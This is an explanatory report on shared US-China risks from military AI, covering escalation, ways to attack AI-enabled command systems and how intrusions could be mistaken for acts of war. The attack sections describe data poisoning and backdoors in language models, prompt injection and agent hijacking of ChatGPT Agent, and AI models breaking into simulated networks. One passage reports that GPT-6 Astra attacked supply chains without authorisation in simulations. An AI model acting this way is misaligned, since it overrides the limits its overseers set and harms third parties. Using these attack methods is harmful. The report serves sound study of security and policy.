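# Bilateral governance of military AI risks shared by the United States and China

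## Why do the United States and China share risks from military AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software, most of it using machine learning, that armed forces and intelligence services use to sort surveillance data, pick out targets, steer drones, draft assessments and recommend actions. The United States and China lead in the technology, and each regards the other as its main competitor. Bilateral governance consists of the talks the two governments hold with each other, the statements they issue and the communication lines they keep open for emergencies to address the resulting dangers. It differs from multilateral governance, which takes place through the United Nations and conferences of many states.

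The United States and China need bilateral governance of military AI because a failure in one side's military software can hurt the other side. If an intruder or a faulty dataset causes Chinese software to give a false warning of an American attack, China may fire on American forces, and both governments would then have to defuse the crisis or fight.

### Command systems and how crises grow

Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. For example, a headquarters exercises command and control when it receives a radar track, judges the aircraft hostile and sends a fighter to meet it. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the part reserved for nuclear weapons. It consists of the warning sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide whether to use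 nuclear weapons and order their use. NC3 includes satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and the procedure a missile crew uses to check that a launch order comes from the president.

In an AI-enabled command system, AI sorts data, identifies targets, drafts assessments or proposes actions. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the Pentagon. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes how Maven combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps so that commanders and analysts can make decisions in real time.

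A decision-support system is software that advises a human who keeps the formal authority to decide, such as a program that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve. Palantir describes Maven as such a system, maintaining that humans select and approve the targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. The pace of targeting partly determines how much control that authority gives people in practice. Terrill reports that US officials described using Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every three minutes. Many officers work in parallel, so each could have had more than three minutes per decision, but they still have a great deal of machine output to check.

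A misperception is a false belief about what another state has done, can do or intends. In spring 2026, American forces acted on a misperception when they prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo, according to CNN's sources, as reported by Hindustan Times.

Escalation, the growth of a conflict in violence or extent, can happen even when nobody wants a larger war. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts deliberately without knowing that it is crossing a line that matters to the other. For example, American aircraft might jam a Chinese radar to protect themselves in a conventional fight. If Beijing also relies on that radar for nuclear warning, it might conclude that Washington is blinding it before a nuclear strike. In accidental escalation, the conflict grows because of an event nobody ordered, such as a drone firing on a patrol boat because of a software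 malfunction. A government can reduce inadvertent escalation by learning where its rival's lines lie. To reduce accidental escalation, it needs reliable machines and, when those fail, a way to convince its rival that the shot was a mistake.

### What makes a risk shared

The United States and China share a risk when a failure on one side harms both and neither can remove the risk alone. As an illustration, suppose each country's military AI systems have a 2 per cent chance each year of setting off a serious crisis by mistake. If the two chances are independent, both countries face a yearly risk of 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or just under 4 per cent. If the United States made its own systems perfectly reliable, both countries would still face a 2 per cent risk from Chinese systems, which American engineers cannot repair. In practice, the two chances are unlikely to be independent, because periods of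 tension raise both and each side's software monitors the other's forces for unusual movements.

The United States and China share the risk of AI failures that can start a conflict or widen one. Many AI failures do neither. If a Chinese logistics program sends fuel to the wrong port, the mistake harms China and may benefit the United States. The same is true of a targeting model that misses during a war, as long as the misses do not widen the war.

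Ordinary military competition differs from shared risk because one side's loss is the other's gain. A faster American targeting system, for example, makes Chinese forces easier to hit, and talks will not make that a shared problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew this distinction after the November 2026 summit, where he said President Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. Frudd (2026) reports that Bessent called the race in "super intelligence" (the Trump administration's term for AI) and the question of human involvement "two very different" matters. He said the United States must stay ahead in the race, but that human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

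A command system that is vulnerable to attack is both a target for a rival's military and a danger to it. An intruder can read plans in peacetime, or in war can switch the system off or feed it false data. But a deceived commander still controls real weapons and may use them against the deceiver. Chinese officers thus have reason both to want flaws in the Pentagon's software and to fear them, and American officers are in the same position towards China's. This makes cooperation awkward. A government that warns its rival of a weakness loses a way into the rival's system, but if it keeps quiet, a third party or an accident could trigger the fault.

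Qi Haotian of Peking University argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* (2026) that each country's deployments press the other to match them, until both could "win the race but lose security". He thinks this is worse than the usual security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another feel less safe and lead it to respond in kind, because both governments hope that AI will shift the existing balance in their favour rather than merely preserve it. If he is right, reassurance has limits, since a state that is openly seeking an advantage can hardly prove that its intentions are defensive. The two governments could still agree to avoid outcomes that both would regret.

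Some of those outcomes require no malfunction. Qi points to AI that helps the stronger side find the weaker side's nuclear forces. The weaker side may then doubt that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate, and in a crisis it would feel pressure to use them before losing them. An American system that worked as designed would therefore put Americans in more danger. Qi also argues that the problem is larger than who controls "the button", because AI is used at many points in the chain of people and machines that informs a leader. A president may keep sole authority over nuclear use and still rely on an assessment that software distorted earlier in that chain.

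The United States and Russia share the same kind of risk, because each depends on the other's warning systems and commanders to tell an error from an attack. India and Pakistan do too, but they have far less time to find out what has happened because they share a border.

### What the American military does with AI

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memorandum setting out its current AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, commits to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force and starts seven "Pace-Setting Projects". The project closest to command systems, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for battle management and decision support. It covers work from planning a campaign to executing the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.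 Another project, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.

The memorandum's main priority is speed. Hegseth wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what its users intend. These orders do not abolish testing, but they leave testers less time to find faults, some of which would be of a kind that also endangers China.

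Qi cites an older restraint, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and that certain autonomous weapons undergo senior review before development and again before fielding. The January memorandum does not mention the directive, but it orders officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy.

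Maven gives firmer evidence of what is in use than a strategy, which states intent. It grew out of a project that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery, and in March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which brings stable long-term funding. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. At the same conference, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war. Both men were promoting the system, and neither figure measures how often its suggestions were wrong. The Marine Corps had already moved its situation reports from a manual process into a Maven application, so the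 reports that commanders read are now in the same system as the software that analyses them. In October it opened Maven to all its commands.

The Autonomous Warfare Command is at a much earlier stage and is still only a plan. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star command that would speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the services. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon needs legislation from Congress and aims to establish the command by 1 October 2027, and that a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. A Pentagon memorandum published on 3 December set milestones, including naming a candidate to lead the command by early January, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes the command's prospects in Congress as doubtful.

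### What is known about the Chinese military, and what is inferred

China's counterpart to the American strategy is "intelligentization", the integration of AI into military operations and strategy. RAND (2026), an American research institute, studied publications and statements of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, up to mid-2025. It found that the PLA treats AI as central to intelligentization, which is a top priority for Xi and is meant to help China match or surpass the US military by mid-century.

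Chinese leaders state that ambition themselves, and the next best evidence of it is procurement. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's CSET, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. It highlights requests for decision-support systems, including some that would use openly available data to inform strategic decisions and others that would support tactical decisions such as targeting. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a system to command and control groups of unmanned vehicles using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model.

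A request for proposals shows that a unit wanted a system, but not whether a supplier delivered it, whether it worked or whether any commander relies on it. The sample may also understate the PLA's work on AI, because the PLA has no need to advertise its most sensitive projects. The Pentagon's December 2025 annual report on China describes Chinese investment during 2024 in AI for unmanned systems, surveillance, cyber operations and "decision-making assistance" (DefenseScoop, 2025). But Pentagon analysts judge that China is still developing the concepts and capabilities that intelligentized warfare would require, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*.

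Claims about China's motives are less certain. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports outside analysts' interpretation that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command, fear that a fast conflict would overwhelm it, and want AI to make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience. If so, Beijing might rely on machine advice more than Washington does, and an error in that advice would affect more decisions. But a wish to keep up with the United States would also explain China's purchases of military AI.

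American officials publicly boast about user numbers and strike rates, while outsiders must piece together the Chinese programme from speeches and tenders. An American planner who cannot tell which Chinese systems are in service has to guess how a Chinese headquarters would make decisions in a crisis, and such guesses can lead to misperceptions.

### Limiting weapons, or making conduct easier to read

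Governments have two broad ways of dealing with dangers of this kind, arms control and confidence-building measures. Arms control limits what a state may own, test or deploy. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Confidence-building measures make a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its weapons, usually through voluntary steps such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test.

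Araya and He (2024), in *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI*, look back to the Cold War treaties and call for new arms control to cover AI and robotics. Compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors could count missiles and watch crews destroy them, but an army can copy a model in minutes and hide it on an ordinary server. If the Pentagon keeps to its 30-day schedule, a model inspected in spring may be out of service by summer. Confidence-building measures are less demanding. Qi, for instance, proposes a channel through which the two militaries would promptly tell each other about AI accidents and anomalies, without either side having to give up a system or open its code. But such a measure removes no dangerous system, and a government can ignore it when it is needed.

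Talks about either approach take place on two tracks. Track 1 is official dialogue between governments, whose representatives can commit their states. Track 2 is unofficial dialogue between experts, who lack that authority and can therefore test ideas that officials could not safely voice. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began Track 2 talks on AI in national security about 2019 and had held nine meetings by February 2024. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published just before the first official talks, reports that the two teams had reached a common understanding that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

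The teams had a harder time with vocabulary. For the first six entries in a joint glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", they compared the two governments' published definitions instead of trying to write common ones. The organisers' account of their own success calls for some caution, but the glossary points to a practical obstacle. Officials who promise each other "human control" may mean different things by it.

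## How can an AI-enabled command system be attacked?

Whatever the two governments mean by "human control", a commander can judge only what an AI-enabled command system shows. That information passes through sensors, models, a network and a screen, and an attacker can interfere with any of them.

Suppose during a crisis over Taiwan, an American drone photographs a truck-mounted missile launcher leaving a garrison on the Chinese coast. An image model labels the vehicle. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, combines the label with other reports in a short assessment. A network carries the assessment to a headquarters, where a symbol appears on the commander's map. Tampering at any of these steps could make the launcher appear as a fuel truck or keep it off the map. A Chinese headquarters tracking an American destroyer would face the same problem.

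### Theft, disruption and steering

An attacker may want to steal information, for instance by copying the drone's pictures to learn what the Americans know. Another may want to make the system slow, unavailable or obviously unreliable. A more ambitious attacker tries to steer it towards a chosen conclusion, such as "fuel truck".

Staff notice a degraded system quickly because the map freezes or fills with nonsense, and they can fall back on radios and paper. Theft is harder to spot, and a careful spy can stay in a network for years. But stolen files have to leave the network, so defenders can look for odd logins and outgoing traffic. Steering is the hardest to notice because the assessments still read well and the map looks normal. Models also mislabel vehicles when nobody has attacked them, so even an error that staff catch is weak evidence of an attack.

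An attacker can steer an AI model without breaking the system owner's rules, by painting a vehicle or publishing a web page. The software still runs as written, and the fault lies in patterns that the model learned from data, which engineers cannot read like lines of code. They may have to retrain the model, and they will struggle to prove that retraining removed the fault. In conventional hacking, an intruder uses a flaw in the code or a stolen password to do something the owner's rules forbid. Defenders can patch a code flaw once they find it, and they may be able to trace in logs what the intruder touched. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since an intruder who has broken in conventionally can edit the records that a model relies on.

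### What the sensor records

A launcher's crew can attack an AI model that identifies targets from images without hacking it, by disguising the launcher. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that the PLA is teaching troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. Defense One (2025) describes coatings and emitters that make one type of vehicle look like another to those sensors and imitate the other type's engine vibration.

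Armies have long used decoys, but a disguise meant to fool an AI model has to change only the features the model relies on, which may not be the ones a person would notice. Every copy of the model relies on the same features, so a disguise that works once may work against a whole force until engineers retrain the model.

If the model mislabels a disguised launcher as a fuel truck, the commander sees a fuel truck, perhaps with a high confidence score beside it. The error can be detected if another source conflicts with the label, such as a satellite image showing a launcher in the same place an hour earlier, or if an analyst looks at the original photograph. Defenders can compare different kinds of sensor, keep the raw images easy to access and test their models on disguised vehicles. PLA leaders also drill their teams to spot machine errors, according to Singer and Graham.

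Defense One also describes flooding the sensors with electromagnetic noise, which degrades the system instead of steering it. The commander would know that something was wrong but would lose sight of the launcher.

### What the model learned from

An attacker could also have corrupted the image model's training data months earlier, a method called data poisoning. For example, the attacker might have added pictures of launchers with a certain marking and labeled them "fuel truck". This can create a backdoor, which means the model works normally until an image contains a trigger, here the marking, and then gives the attacker's answer. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they do not include the trigger, so the commander sees a system with a good record.

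Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied how much data an attacker would have to corrupt (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

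The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. This held even though the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

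Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. They gave Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A military that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own records would have to worry about insiders and contractors who can add to those records, although researchers know less about how practical such an attack would be.

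None of this demonstrates an attack on a command system. Gibberish output makes a model less useful, but a commander would notice it. The team also built a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, which is closer to steering what the model says. Producing a plausible false assessment is more complex and might require more poisoned examples. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one set of experiments, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor. The figure of 250 also comes from language models and may not hold for an image model like the one in the launcher example.

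Defenders can record where training data came from, filter it and search the trained model for hidden triggers. In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey describes moving the Army's scattered data to a protected place and running AI on it there. This helps protect the Army's own data, but not the public web pages that a commercial model learned from before the Army bought it.

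### The model and its suppliers

Companies supply much of the software in a modern command system, and they reuse code and models from elsewhere. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with one of these components before it reaches the military, which then installs the attacker's changes along with the genuine product. The system looks normal to the commander, and the altered component may carry the supplier's approval.

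The US Army found weaknesses of this sort in its Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) platform, which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, assessed an early prototype in a memo of 5 September 2025. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," he wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), which draws on Reuters reporting, any authorised user could open every application and all data regardless of clearance, and the system did not log their actions. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to be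 assessed.

Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetectable access. Without logs, a commander who doubted a report would have had no reliable way to find out who had changed it. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's explanation for the problems: "There seems to be a rush to get capabilities into the system".

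Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, replied that the Army had since worked with the developer to sort and mitigate the vulnerabilities, Collins (2025) reports. Anduril, the company leading the prototype, called the memo an outdated snapshot. Its partner Palantir said that no one had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. That claim is compatible with the memo, because the flaws that Reuters counted were in other companies' applications.

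In June 2026 the Army moved beyond the prototype and chose Anduril, with Palantir, to supply the platform's common data layer (Breaking Defense, 2026). By August NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews, and that the Army excludes vendors that cannot meet its security requirements. During one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

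The memo shows that the prototype was vulnerable, but not that anyone broke into it. The Army's own reviewer found the faults early, as such reviews are meant to do. Outsiders cannot check the repairs, because the public accounts of them come from the Army and its contractors. The quarantine is encouraging, since monitoring can catch a malicious program that a code scan missed. Monitoring would probably miss an application that behaved normally but passed on slightly false data.

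### Documents that contain instructions

Once the image model has labelled the vehicle, the language model processes the label together with intercepted messages, allies' reports and public posts. A language model receives its instructions and the material it analyses as one stream of text, and it does not reliably distinguish between them. An outsider can therefore write a document containing a sentence that the model follows as an instruction, such as one to leave out anything about the garrison. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or agent hijacking when the model can also take actions.

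In July 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, tested an attack on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two software flaws that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. By combining the flaws with agent hijacking, the team got past those protections in about half its attempts. An attacker could then have controlled the computers the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to.

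ChatGPT Agent is a commercial product that works on the open web. An attacker would have far fewer ways into a classified assistant, but analysts would still feed it documents from outside.

The commander would see a fluent summary with one fact missing or altered. Anyone who read the original documents could find the error, but the summary is meant to save people that work. Linking every statement to its source makes spot checks faster. Engineers can also limit the damage by requiring a person's approval before a model that has processed untrusted text can send, delete or change anything.

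### The network

An intruder who controls the network can copy the assessment, block it or change it on the way to headquarters. Staff may notice a missing assessment, but a changed one looks genuine unless the system checks its digital signature, a code that stops matching when someone alters the message. Even then, an intruder who controls the computer that signs messages can get round the check.

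AISI has tested whether AI models can break through a network without human help. It gives them access to "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks, and counts how often they reach a set goal. The first range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete it, as told in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model failed on the second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A newer version of the same model completed both ranges within weeks, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

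Those two networks had no defenders, and the models began with access to them. AISI then built a series of harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy. This range imitates a research company with separate corporate, management and research domains, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection against malicious programs. AISI planted no weaknesses in it. AISI gave the models only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research domain, and they had to find a route by experimenting.

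| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower (May 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
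| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* is the source of the run counts for Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, an attacker could afford many attempts. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took just over five hours, while AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

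Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff had several models search a test copy of the institute's research platform for faults. The staff found and fixed several faults, including a cloud setting that allowed an attacker to impersonate other users. Older defences also help. Dividing a network into sections slows an intruder, and staff who watch it around the clock may see the intruder moving between sections.

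### The display

The assessment finally appears on the commander's screen. An attacker who can alter the display software does not have to change any stored report. Moving the launcher's symbol, lowering its confidence score or placing it at the bottom of a long list may be enough. Staff can detect this by comparing the screen with the underlying records, if they have the time and think to do so. Army leaders describe the goal of AI in command and control as enabling "human decisions at machine speed", according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. The closer the Army comes to that goal, the less time staff will have for such comparisons.

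A second display running different software helps soldiers catch false symbols, and so does a map kept without software. Axios found that some soldiers at the Army's exercise in August 2026 kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their NGC2 tablets. A whiteboard can expose a false symbol if soldiers fill it in from radio reports, but it will show the same error if they copy it from the tablet.

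### From a test network to a classified one

A classified command network differs from Zero Energy in ways that mostly favour the defender. Militaries usually keep such networks off the internet, so an attacker must first get in through an insider, a supplier or a device someone carries in. The Astra models did not need to do this because a faulty router setting gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. No human defenders were watching the range. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details.

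Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result did not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Tests on real products support his caution. Irregular, a security company that evaluated GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, set it 226 tasks involving current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 tasks, but none in the hardest category, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On separate tasks that measured how well the models avoided detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nevertheless puts Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model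 can qualify for this level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened".

The tests may also understate the danger. AISI called its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and said that a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve on them. Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Military systems are not always better protected than company systems. Zero Energy kept its research systems in a separate domain, whereas the NGC2 prototype of September 2025 let any authorised user open every application.

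AISI's network tests did not measure whether an attacker could control what a command system concludes. The Zero Energy test ended when a model recovered the scrambled form of an administrator's password. To hide the launcher, an intruder would still have to find the right record, alter it to match every other report, and keep it consistent with new images as they arrived. The evidence that AI can help an attacker break into a network is therefore much stronger than the evidence that an attacker can control a command system's conclusions.

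### Why both militaries are exposed

American and Chinese language models share a basic design, the transformer, and are trained partly on the same public web pages. A poisoned page could end up in the training data of both sides' models, and a prompt injection written for one side's models might work on the other's. Both militaries also rely on models that companies trained. Pentagon staff who use commercial models through GenAI.mil cannot fully inspect what those models learned, and neither could the PLA unit that asked for a system based on DeepSeek.

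Open-source software can also give both militaries the same flaws. During Irregular's tests, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Irregular did not name the database, so outsiders cannot tell whether either military uses it, but open-source software is available to both.

AI models that can help carry out cyberattacks are becoming available to people outside the two governments. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models, which users reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open models with Astra's cyber abilities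 to appear during 2027. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a closed model but can't take back a model that someone has downloaded. The United States and China could therefore each face an intruder who works for neither government.

A state that uses an AI agent to attack a rival's command system may not be able to control what else the agent attacks. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An agent that did this in a real operation might damage suppliers whose products other countries also use.

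The two militaries have somewhat different vulnerabilities. NGC2's many vendors give an attacker a wide choice of companies to compromise. The PLA has sought systems that use openly available data to inform strategic decisions, and anyone can publish false material for such a system to collect. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025), published by the American research institute FPRI, argues that the PLA's reliance on AI-driven command carries significant risks.

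Each side is also considering how to exploit the other's weaknesses. The PLA trains in deceiving AI. On the American side, C4ISRNET's opinion article *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes polluting the data of Chinese language models or attacking them through their prompts. The CSET researchers who studied the PLA's procurement recommend that Washington prepare to counter Chinese decision-support systems while talking to Beijing about minimum technical standards for them. The talks could cover general protections, such as keeping logs or checking the origin of data, without discussing particular flaws.

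## When could an intrusion or an AI accident be taken for an act of war?

Each military wants a way into the other's command systems, so each has to expect intruders in its own. Suppose technicians at a Chinese missile headquarters find hidden software on a server during a dispute over Taiwan. Their commander may have to act before they can determine who put it there or what it is for.

### Why an intrusion does not reveal its purpose

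James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, distinguishes cyber espionage from cyber attack in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020). Espionage collects data from a system without otherwise damaging it. An attack undermines the system's operations, usually by corrupting data or making it unavailable. But spies and attackers begin in the same way, by gaining access, mapping the network and trying to stay hidden.

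An attacker also has to start early. Buchanan explains in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that a state can build a missile at home and send it abroad when war comes, but it usually has to tailor a cyber weapon to a particular network, which means entering that network beforehand to study it. A government that wants only the option of attacking in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime, and it may leave malicious software in place, switched off, for years.

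Some intruders are trying to defend themselves. According to leaked documents that Buchanan describes, the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, broke into computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions and learned who their past victims and future targets were. A government might likewise enter a rival's nuclear networks to reassure itself that no launch is coming. The victim can see that a foreigner is inside but not why, and a defensive intruder could always decide later to attack. According to Buchanan, the attackers who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco and the film studio Sony needed no more access than a defensive intruder does.

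Investigators can analyze the software to find out whether it can delete or alter anything, but Acton warns that in a crisis this may take longer than the leaders have. Even proof that a program can only copy files would not rule out a destructive attack, because the intruder could send a destructive program through the same flaw until the defenders found and closed it.

### How much suspicion matters

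Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the analyst's difficulty precise. Suppose that in calm times an analyst thinks any foreign intruder in the network has a 10 per cent chance of preparing an attack and a 90 per cent chance of merely spying. Suppose also that each kind of intruder has the same chance, say 50 per cent, of leaving the traces that the technicians found. The revised probability of attack preparation is:

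(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.10

The analyst's estimate stays at 10 per cent. In a crisis, an analyst who began at 40 per cent would stay at 40 by the same arithmetic. The discovery is alarming because it confirms that someone is inside, but the estimate of what the intruder wants depends entirely on what the analyst already believed about the rival.

Stronger evidence would help, though perhaps not enough. If the software can erase disks, and attackers are twice as likely as spies to install such software, the calm analyst's estimate of the chance of an attack rises from 10 to 18 per cent and the crisis analyst's from 40 to 57. Only the crisis analyst would then think an attack more likely than not. Real analysts would also look at troop movements and intercepted conversations, which may distinguish an attack from spying better than anything on the server.

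Finding no sign of an intrusion may not reassure a government if its officials believe that a rival's best attacks leave no trace. Acton points out that they might then attribute the failure of a nuclear communications system to an attack when the real cause was bad design or ageing parts. The system's operators would have a motive to encourage that belief if they would otherwise be blamed for the failure.

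Beijing probably starts out more suspicious than Washington about threats to its nuclear forces. Acton cites two Chinese scholars, Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who found that Chinese analysts are acutely aware that hackers might get into the country's nuclear command system. Washington is more confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, but it might still treat Chinese spying on them as a prelude to a nuclear attack.

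### When nuclear and conventional forces share equipment

*Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) uses "entanglement" for interactions between the nuclear and non-nuclear domains. These arise when nuclear and non-nuclear forces share sensors, networks or bases, or when a conventional weapon can threaten a nuclear one. For instance, China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an American officer who sees one on a satellite image cannot tell which it carries.

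Until the mid-1980s, American warning satellites served only to detect the launch of nuclear-armed missiles, according to a passage by Acton in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. They now also trigger defences against conventional missiles, which entangles their nuclear and conventional roles. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks observes that if the satellites had only their original role, Russia or China would have little reason to attack them except to prepare for nuclear war. The conventional role gives China another military reason to disable them. An attack on the satellites is therefore weaker evidence of a coming nuclear strike than it once was, but it would reduce Washington's ability to detect one just as much.

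Suppose China disables an American early-warning satellite during a war over Taiwan so that its conventional missiles can get past the defences of an American base in the region. Washington could conclude that Beijing is clearing the way for a nuclear strike on American cities. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) calls this "misinterpreted warning". The United States might respond with nuclear threats or by striking anti-satellite weapons deep inside China. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon threatened to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on command and warning systems.

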